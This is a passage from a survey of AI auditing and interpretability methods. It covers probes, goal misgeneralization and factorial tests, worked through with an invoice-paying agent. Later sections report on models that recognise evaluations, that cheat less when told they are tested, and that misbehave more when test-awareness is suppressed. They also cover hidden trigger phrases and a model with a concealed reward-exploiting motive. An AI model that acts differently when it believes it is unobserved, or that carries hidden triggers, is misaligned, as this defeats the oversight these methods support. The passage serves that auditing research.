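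When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations slightly away from the assistant end of the axis, the models more readily took on other identities. Pushing further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Keeping the activations within a normal range reduced harmful responses. So the models' behaviour depends on this direction, at least for changes of this kind.

The basic experiments on presence and use date from 2019 and 2020, when the leading language models were far smaller than they are now. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe had read a property from the model or had simply learned the task itself. Their probes had to identify the part of speech of each word from the activations of a model called ELMo, choosing from 45 tags. They then created a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random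 tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe could learn these tags only by memorising them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

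The three probes did almost equally well on real tags, but the large one could memorise nearly any tags. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

Hewitt and Liang drew the random tags with about the same frequencies as the real ones. If there were only one real tag, every random tag would be identical to it. The probe would then score 100% on both the real and the random tags, and selectivity would be 0, which would at least give the auditor a reason not to trust the 100%.

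Later researchers found problems with control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. Judged by this gap, known as selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, but another experiment in the paper gave evidence against that ranking. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations can't contain the information needed to predict random tags.

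Control tasks are still used despite these objections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* randomises the directions as well as the labels, and compares its results with how much each control varies by chance.

The experiment closest to the invoice log is in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020). They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one set of models only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which were 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it couldn't help with the task.

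The researchers then trained a probe on sentences in both tenses. It predicted the tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy was 82.9% for the same type of model trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information came from *word embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. For models of this type trained on the full dataset, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when they started with random embeddings instead.

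This shows that a model can encode a distinction its training task never required, and that a probe can detect a property that was constant in training if the probe's own examples vary in that property. But the probe doesn't show whether a model trained only on past-tense pairs would give different answers about present-tense ones. That would require testing the model on present-tense pairs.

### Amnesic probing

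Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property from a model's activations. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from all of the activations.
3. Repeat until no new probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on what is left and measure how much its predictions change.

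Removing many directions might hurt performance regardless of what they represent, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They made both kinds of removal in the final layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. Before any removal, BERT recovered about 94% of words in a version of the test where it could see the word itself.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | After random removal |
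|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing part-of-speech information did a great deal of harm. The probe could also detect where phrases start, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removing the property, although six is a small number for a correlation.

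The results for phrases were a little different when BERT had to predict a hidden word, the task it was built for. Removing the starts of phrases lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for random removal. Removing the ends lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random removal. So BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries after all. The gap between what information a model contains and what it uses also appears in much newer systems, such as the robot-control models that Jiang and colleagues studied.

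Amnesic probing doesn't work when the property being probed is constant. The agent is authorised throughout the invoice log, so always answering "authorised" scores 100%. No probe can beat that, so the procedure ends without removing anything. The agent's behaviour doesn't change, and a careless auditor might conclude that it doesn't use its authority. Elazar and colleagues reason that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. That inference may be reasonable for a property that varies, but it is wrong for a constant.

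The auditor can avoid the error by finding the direction from her test cases and removing it from the activations of a logged invoice. In the two-number layer, this changes (2, 5) to (2, 0). The agent then stops paying if it respects its authority and still pays if it ignores it. As with zero ablation, the test works only because 0 happens to represent "no authority" here.

### Translating activations into text

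A probe can find only the property it was trained to find. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, so researchers don't have to choose a property in advance. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that Anthropic increasingly wants to monitor its models' activations directly because one recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read only a model's text may therefore catch fewer problems.

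Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that translates activations into text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation vector and writes a short explanation. The *reconstructor* receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers report as

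fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean)

Always guessing the mean vector scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained versions reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Conveying a constant does not raise the score on this measure. Suppose we trained such a pair only on the invoice log. The reconstructor could return (2, 5) from "matches an order" and (0, 5) from "matches no order", for a perfect score. Neither explanation mentions the 5, but the reconstructor can learn to supply it every time. If the explanation were always "has authority to pay", the reconstructor could do no better than return the mean, (1, 5), for a score of 0.

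The preparation for training can also leave out constants. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first taught the verbaliser to imitate summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote of text they had cut off at a random point. They told Claude that it need not mention the cut, since "this is implicit".

However, the relevant comparison is with the text used to train the tool, not with the auditor's log. About 95% of the training text resembled the general material that language models first learn from, and most of it would have nothing to do with paying invoices. An agent's authority to pay would be unusual in such text, so mentioning it could improve the reconstruction.

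Two of the researchers' cases support this. In the first, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations kept mentioning that language well before the model began to write in it, and rarely mentioned unrelated foreign languages. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The tool had detected something that lasted through much of a conversation but varied between conversations.

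The other case is the model trained to exploit quirks in reward models. The explanations sometimes referred to these quirks even when the prompt was generic, although the tool's training text contained none of the documents that had taught the model about them. The earlier work had found that the feature for these quirks was almost always inactive outside the conversational format, so it wasn't constantly active over the tool's training text either. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), automated auditors uncovered the model's hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in under 3% without it. Versions of the tool trained on a later layer often mentioned individual quirks but not the idea that connects them.

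Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report a test of whether explanations mention conditions that hold in every case. Because the explanations contain many false details, they advise putting more trust in themes that recur across several words, since recurring claims are more often true. This makes constants hard to judge, because a theme that recurs in every explanation could reflect a real constant or a stock phrase. To distinguish them, the auditor could run the agent on the same invoice with its authority withdrawn and see whether the phrase disappears.

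She could instead ask about the authority directly. *LatentQA* describes training a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. With such a tool, she wouldn't have to wait for a constant to be mentioned, but her question could suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built similar tools and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10 percentage points. If every agent in the training examples had authority, such a tool could also learn to answer "yes" without using the activations.

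Another kind of tool applies one fixed calculation to each activation vector and lists the highest-scoring words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which uses a single linear map for each layer. A linear map need not subtract the mean, so a constant component of the activations could raise the scores of the same words on every input. However, the J++ lens also filters out "spurious" words, and this would remove those words if the filter counts words that appear everywhere as spurious.

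Text explanations of a model's activations can help test whether the model uses a piece of information, as well as whether that information is present. Researchers can edit an explanation, convert both versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's activations as it runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this while Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and the model often ended its line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled. An auditor could similarly change "authorised to pay" to "authority withdrawn", but if the agent still paid, she wouldn't know whether it ignored its authority or the edit had failed.

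## Conditions of the environment and missing inputs

Gradients, Shapley values, ablation and probes all need something that can vary, such as a field in the log, a clause in the instructions or an activation. But an agent can depend on facts about its surroundings that don't reach it through any input. Suppose that during the invoice agent's training, only the company's purchasing staff could enter orders, so every order was genuine. The agent learned to pay invoices that match an order. None of its inputs recorded that the orders were genuine, so an auditor has no input to score or overwrite. If the company later lets suppliers enter their own orders, a fraudster can create an order to match a false invoice, and the agent will pay it.

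### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers have studied this kind of dependence in a video game called CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen before. A character starts at the far left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The layout differs from level to level, but the coin is always at the end, so an agent that learns to go right earns the same reward as one that learns to get the coin.

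Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game using *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts an agent so that it earns more reward. The only reward was 10 points for the coin. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

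The number of coins collected doesn't show the problem clearly, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

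When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it, even though the incentive was weak. If an agent that ignores the coin picks it up by accident in 55% of the random levels, it misses at most 45% of 2%, or 0.9%, of all the coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But there is no general rule for how much variation is enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agents Langosco and colleagues trained kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

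*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can produce an agent with the wrong goal if the levels that would expose that goal are rare enough. It proposes minimising the agent's worst expected shortfall instead. A level with a misplaced coin then matters however rare it is, but the trainer still needs a source of such levels.

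### What attribution showed about the coin

Langosco and colleagues' agent has an *actor* that chooses the moves and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also mapped the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to the image, and the map highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

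Someone who saw only the attribution map might have concluded that the critic relied on both the coin and the wall. Removing the coin from the image corrects this mistake, and the researchers could have done that on training levels before anyone thought of moving the coin. Comparing unaltered training images would have been less useful because the coin was always next to the wall.

When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. An attribution map of the picture can show which obstacle made the agent jump, but it can't show the direction "right" or the fact that going right used to lead to a coin, because neither is an object in the picture.

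### Checking saliency maps by changing the game

A *saliency map* colours the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed how researchers had used such maps to explain game-playing agents. It found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of this kind by changing the state of the game, such as an object's position, instead of blurring or masking pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. The saliency map highlights such a gap, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. But when they shifted the bricks sideways, the gap became more salient in some positions and less in others. Moving the ball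 and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. The gap's salience seems to have depended on its location, which one couldn't tell from the original picture.

In their second game, Amidar, which is similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. Amidar runs exactly the same way every time, so the agent might have memorised which move goes with which score. The researchers froze the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, occasionally reset it to zero or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, usually by getting it killed early, but the score's salience followed nearly the same course as before. The correlation between changes in reward and changes in salience ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

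The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it was a poor guide to how the agent would behave when the score changed. It also has no region that represents the fact that the game repeats itself exactly, which would make memorising moves worthwhile.

### Training variety and readable features

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives a more favourable picture of attribution. It studies an agent trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun. The researchers calculated how features in one of the network's hidden layers affected its estimate of success, and found features for coins, enemies, buzzsaws and other objects. The network briefly seemed to mistake a yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin, and its estimate rose from 95% to 98%. This is evidence that this network's estimate responded to coins, but not that the agent would turn back for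 one in the middle of a level.

The features were readable only when the training levels were varied. The researchers trained two agents for each number of levels, and two people judged how many features made sense. These are the averages:

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
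| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

Success on the training levels hardly changed, so it did not reveal the failures on new levels. An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how long each one took.

Hilton and colleagues suggest a *diversity hypothesis*, that a network usually develops readable features at a given level of detail, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training varied enough at that level. In CoinRun, the arrangement of objects varied and the features were about objects. If the hypothesis is right, a readable feature should be especially hard to find for something that never varied in training. But Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The judging was subjective, the judges could partly guess the number of game levels, and they stopped once the trend seemed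 clear.

### Triggering and structuring causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, from *Explaining Behavior* (1988), helps locate the influence of a constant like the coin's position. When a room cools and the thermostat turns on the furnace, the drop in temperature is the *triggering cause*, which explains why the furnace came on when it did. The *structuring cause* is the electrician's work in wiring the thermostat to the furnace, which explains why a drop in temperature turns on the furnace and not, for example, the lights.

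Dretske argued that, through learning, an internal state can come to control a movement because the state indicated, at the time, a condition in which the movement was useful. The state can keep this control after it stops reliably indicating that condition.

A match triggers the invoice agent's payment. Part of the structuring cause is that matching orders were genuine throughout training. An investigator who asks why the agent paid a fraudster needs to know this, because the match alone makes the payment look correct. In CoinRun, an obstacle ahead triggers a jump, and the coin's fixed position helps explain why the agent learned to run right.

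The methods in the earlier sections look for triggers, because they vary the inputs or activations of a trained agent. We can find a structuring cause by comparing agents that were trained differently. Langosco and colleagues placed 2% of the coins randomly, and Hilton and colleagues varied the number of levels. In Waters's terms, the coin's position is an actual difference-maker in a population of differently trained agents, even though it never varied in the original agent's training.

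Whether the coin's position affects the agent's behavior also depends on when the coin is moved. If it had moved around during training, the agent would have learned to do something else. If somebody moves it after training, the agent acts as before and misses it. So the trained agent's success depends on the coin's position, even though its actions don't.

What stays constant in training doesn't fully determine what an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to pass the line first. Yellow and the line had always appeared together in training, so a preference for either would have earned the same reward. Something about the network or the learning process must have favoured colour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation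 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents trained to pursue objects of a particular colour and shape, and tries to predict such preferences from their training history. It uses a few hidden quantities that change during training, an idea taken from psychological models of how animals learn associations.

### What a robust agent must have learned

These constants would be less worrying if every capable agent had to learn how its environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a *causal model* of it, meaning which variables affect which others and with what probabilities.

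The proof treats the agent's choices as measurements. Here is a simple version with invoices. Paying a genuine invoice is worth 1 to the company, paying a false one costs 1, and not paying is worth 0. A share r of the matching invoices are genuine. Somebody now interferes by making each invoice false with probability m, and tells the agent the value of m. The share of genuine invoices falls to r(1 − m), so the best policy is to pay as long as

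r(1 − m) > 1/2

Suppose an optimal agent stops paying when m reaches 0.375. Then r × 0.625 = 0.5, so r = 0.8. Anyone who watches the agent's choices as m rises can work out r, so the agent's policy contains this information even if nobody intended to teach it.

Richens and Everitt show that, with enough interventions of this kind, we can recover the whole causal model of everything that affects the value of the agent's decision. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

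- The agent performs optimally under every *local intervention*, which changes a variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decision doesn't itself change the parts of the environment that determine how good the decision was. Richens and Everitt expect that this assumption can be dropped.

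The result holds for "almost all" environments, except those where the probabilities take very particular values. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may leave out weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can use it to find good decisions after a change.

The first assumption matters most here. If nobody ever interferes, m is always 0, and paying every matching invoice is the best policy for any r above 1/2. We then can't tell from the agent's choices whether 51% or all of the matching invoices are genuine. Similarly, an agent that ignores its authority is optimal in every situation where the authority is present. The theorem doesn't require an agent to represent a condition that never changes. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to contain less complete causal models.

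An agent may still represent such a condition. The models that Ravichander and colleagues trained on past-tense sentences encoded tense anyway. But we have to test the particular agent to find out, because we can't infer it from good performance.

### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. An observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and notes which one it pursues. By repeating this with different goals, the observer can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error of the estimate is at most

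√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for an event with a probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.075. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the maximum error is about 0.005, almost five times the probability. The theorem is therefore consistent with the agent knowing nothing about the rarer event. If the company revokes permissions this rarely, even a very competent agent may not have learned that it happens.

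Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model of this kind. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that is optimal for every immediate goal, whatever the probabilities are. An agent that considers each invoice separately and is judged only on its next action is close to this case.

The 2025 theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities never change, so an agent's knowledge can reflect a permanent condition without representing it separately. For example, an agent might know that 99% of its payments go through without having learned that this depends on the company's account remaining open. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. So an agent's success at a wide range of tasks in one company's systems is limited evidence about what it would do if those systems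 changed.

They also make clear that the theorem concerns what information the policy contains, and doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent and derives bounds on what the agent could do in environments where nobody has observed it. The paper describes these bounds as a theoretical limit on predictions from behaviour alone, and the invoice log records only behaviour.

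### Cues that are absent

An agent's behaviour can also depend on something being absent. Hilton and colleagues' agent has no memory, so it chooses each move from the current picture. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the share of levels the agent failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 32.20%. The agent had been relying on the absence of a visible buzzsaw as a sign that it could safely keep running. One of its rare failures in the normal game happened in the same way, when a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw.

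The researchers also edited the network to disable the feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose, but only to 12.76%, far below the figure for invisible buzzsaws. Attribution had found a real detector, but the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that attribution missed.

Hilton and colleagues knew that buzzsaws existed, and these appeared in many of the pictures they examined. A cue that appears in none of the examined cases is much harder to find. For example, someone might tamper with a model's training so that it behaves normally unless its input contains a certain phrase. Its normal behaviour then depends on the absence of that phrase.

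Suppose the invoice agent pays whenever a hidden phrase is present (t = 1) and otherwise follows its usual rule, so it computes max(a·b, t). The phrase never appears in the log (t = 0), so the agent behaves there just as it would if it computed a·b. An auditor who suspected the right phrase would have to add it to an invoice that the agent had refused to see its effect, because the agent would pay the other invoices anyway.

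In practice there is no field for t. A picture has a place where a missing object would be, and integrated gradients can give that place a score, as with the empty middle of a handwritten zero, but text has no such place. An auditor can test a prompt of 50 sentences by deleting each one in turn, but there is no limit to what she could add. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible three-token sequences, and testing 1,000 a second would take about a thousand years. Searching the model's activations is similarly difficult, because a feature that detects the phrase may be inactive in every case she examines.

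If she finds no trigger, that is therefore evidence only about the additions she tried. She can still choose useful ones to try, such as a claim that a director has approved the payment, because some additions are much more likely than others to occur in the company's business.

### When every case is a test

To find out whether the agent respects its authority, the auditor can withdraw the authority in a test environment and submit a matching invoice. This varies b but introduces a new constant, because every case she examines is now a test. Suppose the agent has an internal state, loosely a belief, that registers whether the situation looks like a test. It pays a matching invoice if it has authority *or* believes that nobody is testing it.

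| Situation | Match | Authority | Believes it is a test | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, authority in place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test, authority withdrawn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Real work, authority in place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Real work, authority withdrawn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that respects its authority would produce the same results as the top two rows. The tested agent holds the belief throughout the test, so comparing cases within the test cannot show the belief's effect.

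Current models often recognise tests. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *system card* (its published report on the model's testing). IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, which cites these figures, adds that the model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of testing to nearly the American level within a few months. While working through one scenario, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote that the scenario was probably fictional.

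A model's silence about being tested is poor evidence that it doesn't believe it is being tested, so an auditor can't rely on comparing the cases in which it mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. Suppose that both figures for Claude Opus 4.6 applied to the same 1,000 test cases. The model would recognise 800 of them as tests and mention this in 23, so 777 of the 977 silent cases, or nearly 80%, would be recognised tests. The two figures may measure different things, since a model can be able to recognise a test without having considered whether it is being tested. Silence may also be becoming weaker evidence, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

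The problem already affects assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model frequently mentioned being tested, which would have made the results unreliable.

### Changing the belief

Researchers have tried to change the belief directly, for example by telling the model that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the findings as very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work in a single artificial environment.

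OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result with other models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied long tasks in which agents come across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Merely telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the evaluation's objective shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

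The two results may be compatible. The line given to Fable 5.2 said that the benchmark measured *behaviour*, which hints at the objective, and that hint may explain the difference. Or the agents in the OpenAI study may have already suspected a test, so telling them about it would have changed little. Adding a condition that is already present, like granting authority to an agent that already has it, can't show whether behaviour depends on that condition.

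The belief does not always improve behaviour, either. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often said the evaluation was testing something it wasn't. A test can therefore make an agent look either more or less safe than it is.

The opposite approach is to weaken the belief. An Anthropic system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, describes an experiment that suppressed a direction in a model's activations that separates tests from ordinary conversations. The model less often mentioned that it was being tested, and its misbehaviour increased moderately, to a rate above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing random directions had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model is an unlikely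 explanation.

This is good evidence that the model's behaviour in tests depended partly on something that distinguishes tests from conversations. It is weaker evidence that the belief itself was responsible, because the direction might also capture other differences between tests and conversations, and suppressing other directions meant to represent awareness of testing had much smaller effects.

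Developers can also make the cases look less like tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that uses real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, to simulate how people would use the new one. Such cases should be harder to recognize as tests than invented scenarios. But conditions that rarely vary in real use will rarely vary in these cases either. The agent has its authority in nearly all of a company's genuine invoice cases, so an auditor who replayed them would avoid the artificial setting but would again have almost no cases with b = 0.

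## Tests that vary what is normally constant

An auditor can find out whether an agent depends on something that is normally constant by changing it. For the invoice agent, she would submit one invoice that matches an order and one that doesn't, first with the agent's authority in place and then without it. A test like this, which covers every combination of the factors, is called a *factorial test*.

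### The factorial test

| Match | Authority | Agent that respects its authority | Agent that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log already contained the top two rows. With all four, we can compute Cheng and Novick's interaction contrast. For the agent that respects its authority, the contrast is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1, because each factor matters only if the other is present. For the agent that ignores its authority, it is (1 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 0, because the match has the same effect with or without authority.

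There are 16 possible rules for turning two yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output, and the log rules out 12 of them. Submitting a matching invoice without authority rules out two more. Testing the bottom row, where neither condition holds, settles which of the last two is right. It is the only row that would expose an agent that pays in that case.

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a test needs repeated runs. If an agent makes an unauthorized payment in 1% of runs, a test of 100 runs will miss it 37% of the time, and a test of 300 runs about 5% of the time.

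The larger difficulty is the number of conditions. With 30 candidates there are 435 pairs and 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. At one run per second, testing every combination would take 34 years. A faster method is to start from a case in which all 30 conditions hold and remove each one in turn. Those 30 runs identify every condition the agent needs in that case. Another 435 runs, each removing a pair, would find conditions that back each other up, such as the two checks for a match. Testing triples would take 4,060 more.

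Researchers run tests like these on the parts of an agent's setup that normally stay constant, usually removing one part at a time. *TraceBench* (2026) tests agents that look for the root cause of a problem in time-series data. Removing the domain information from the prompt cut GPT-5.5's average accuracy by 28 to 32 percentage points, depending on the setup, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 20 to 25. Labelled examples added little when the prompt included the domain information. Removing each separately doesn't show whether the examples would matter more without the domain information, which would require a run with neither.

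*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) studies agents that manage a limited context by archiving material, recovering it later, and consulting a dashboard that maps their workspace. The full system solved 38 of 75 tasks. It solved 27 without the archive and 28 without the dashboard, but rewording the archive's description or changing the dashboard's format changed the score by only a point or two. Removing both parts would leave about 17 tasks solved if the two losses were independent, or about 27 if the archive helps only when the agent has a dashboard. The agents' behaviour suggests the second. Without the dashboard, they archived material 255 times and recovered it only 57 times, whereas with the full system they archived it 69 times and recovered it 105 times.

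Removing a tool can also change more than the tester intends. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), a study of an agent that writes database queries, points out that a tool may be the agent's only way to observe the system it works on. If the invoice agent uses one tool both to look up its authority and to make payments, removing that tool stops all payments, whether or not the agent respects its authority. The auditor should instead keep the tool and change what it reports about the agent's authority.

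### Inputs that guarantee the output

The tests so far look for changes that would alter the output. We can also look for inputs that are enough to guarantee it. An *abductive explanation* is a set of inputs that meets two conditions:

1. If these inputs keep their actual values, the output stays the same whatever values the other inputs take.
2. Dropping any input from the set would lose this guarantee.

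In symbols, if v holds the actual values and c is the output, a set X meets the first condition when

f(x) = c for every x in the input space with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X

A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of inputs such that changing only those inputs can change the output. An input is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and the relevant inputs turn out to be exactly those that appear in contrastive explanations. For the agent that respects its authority:

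| Case | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Match and authority (paid) | {match, authority} | {match}; {authority} |
| Authority only (refused) | {match} | {match} |
| Neither (refused) | {match}; {authority} | {match, authority} |

In the bottom row, either missing condition guarantees a refusal, so each is an explanation by itself. Similarly, if an agent has two checks for a match and needs only one to succeed, a paid invoice that passes both has two abductive explanations, each consisting of one check and the authority. Both checks are therefore relevant, although ablating them one at a time would not have shown this.

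Relevance can disagree with Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give a function of three inputs in which a relevant input scores exactly zero. We can read it as an invoice agent with two checks, c₁ and c₂, and a setting s that selects one of them:

f = (c₁ and not s) or (c₂ and s)

Suppose an invoice passes both checks while s = 1. Its abductive explanations are {c₁, c₂} and {c₂, s}, so the setting is relevant. But if all eight input combinations are equally likely in the background distribution, the Shapley values are 0.125 for c₁, 0.375 for c₂ and 0 for s.

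This zero has a different cause from the zero for authority in the log, because s varies in the background. Learning that s = 1 lowers the expected payment by 1/4 if we know only that the first check succeeded, and raises it by 1/4 if we know only that the second check succeeded, so the two effects cancel.

A defender of Shapley values could reply that switching s alone wouldn't have changed anything for this invoice, so zero is a reasonable score. That reply doesn't cover a simpler example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. With one choice of its free parameter, the function is:

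| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, x₁ = 1 guarantees the output, and changing x₁ alone would change the output, while changing x₂ alone would not. Yet x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 0.25. The scores add up to the gap between this output and the average of 0.75, as they should, but someone who used them to decide which input to check would check the wrong one. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the same can happen with smooth functions.

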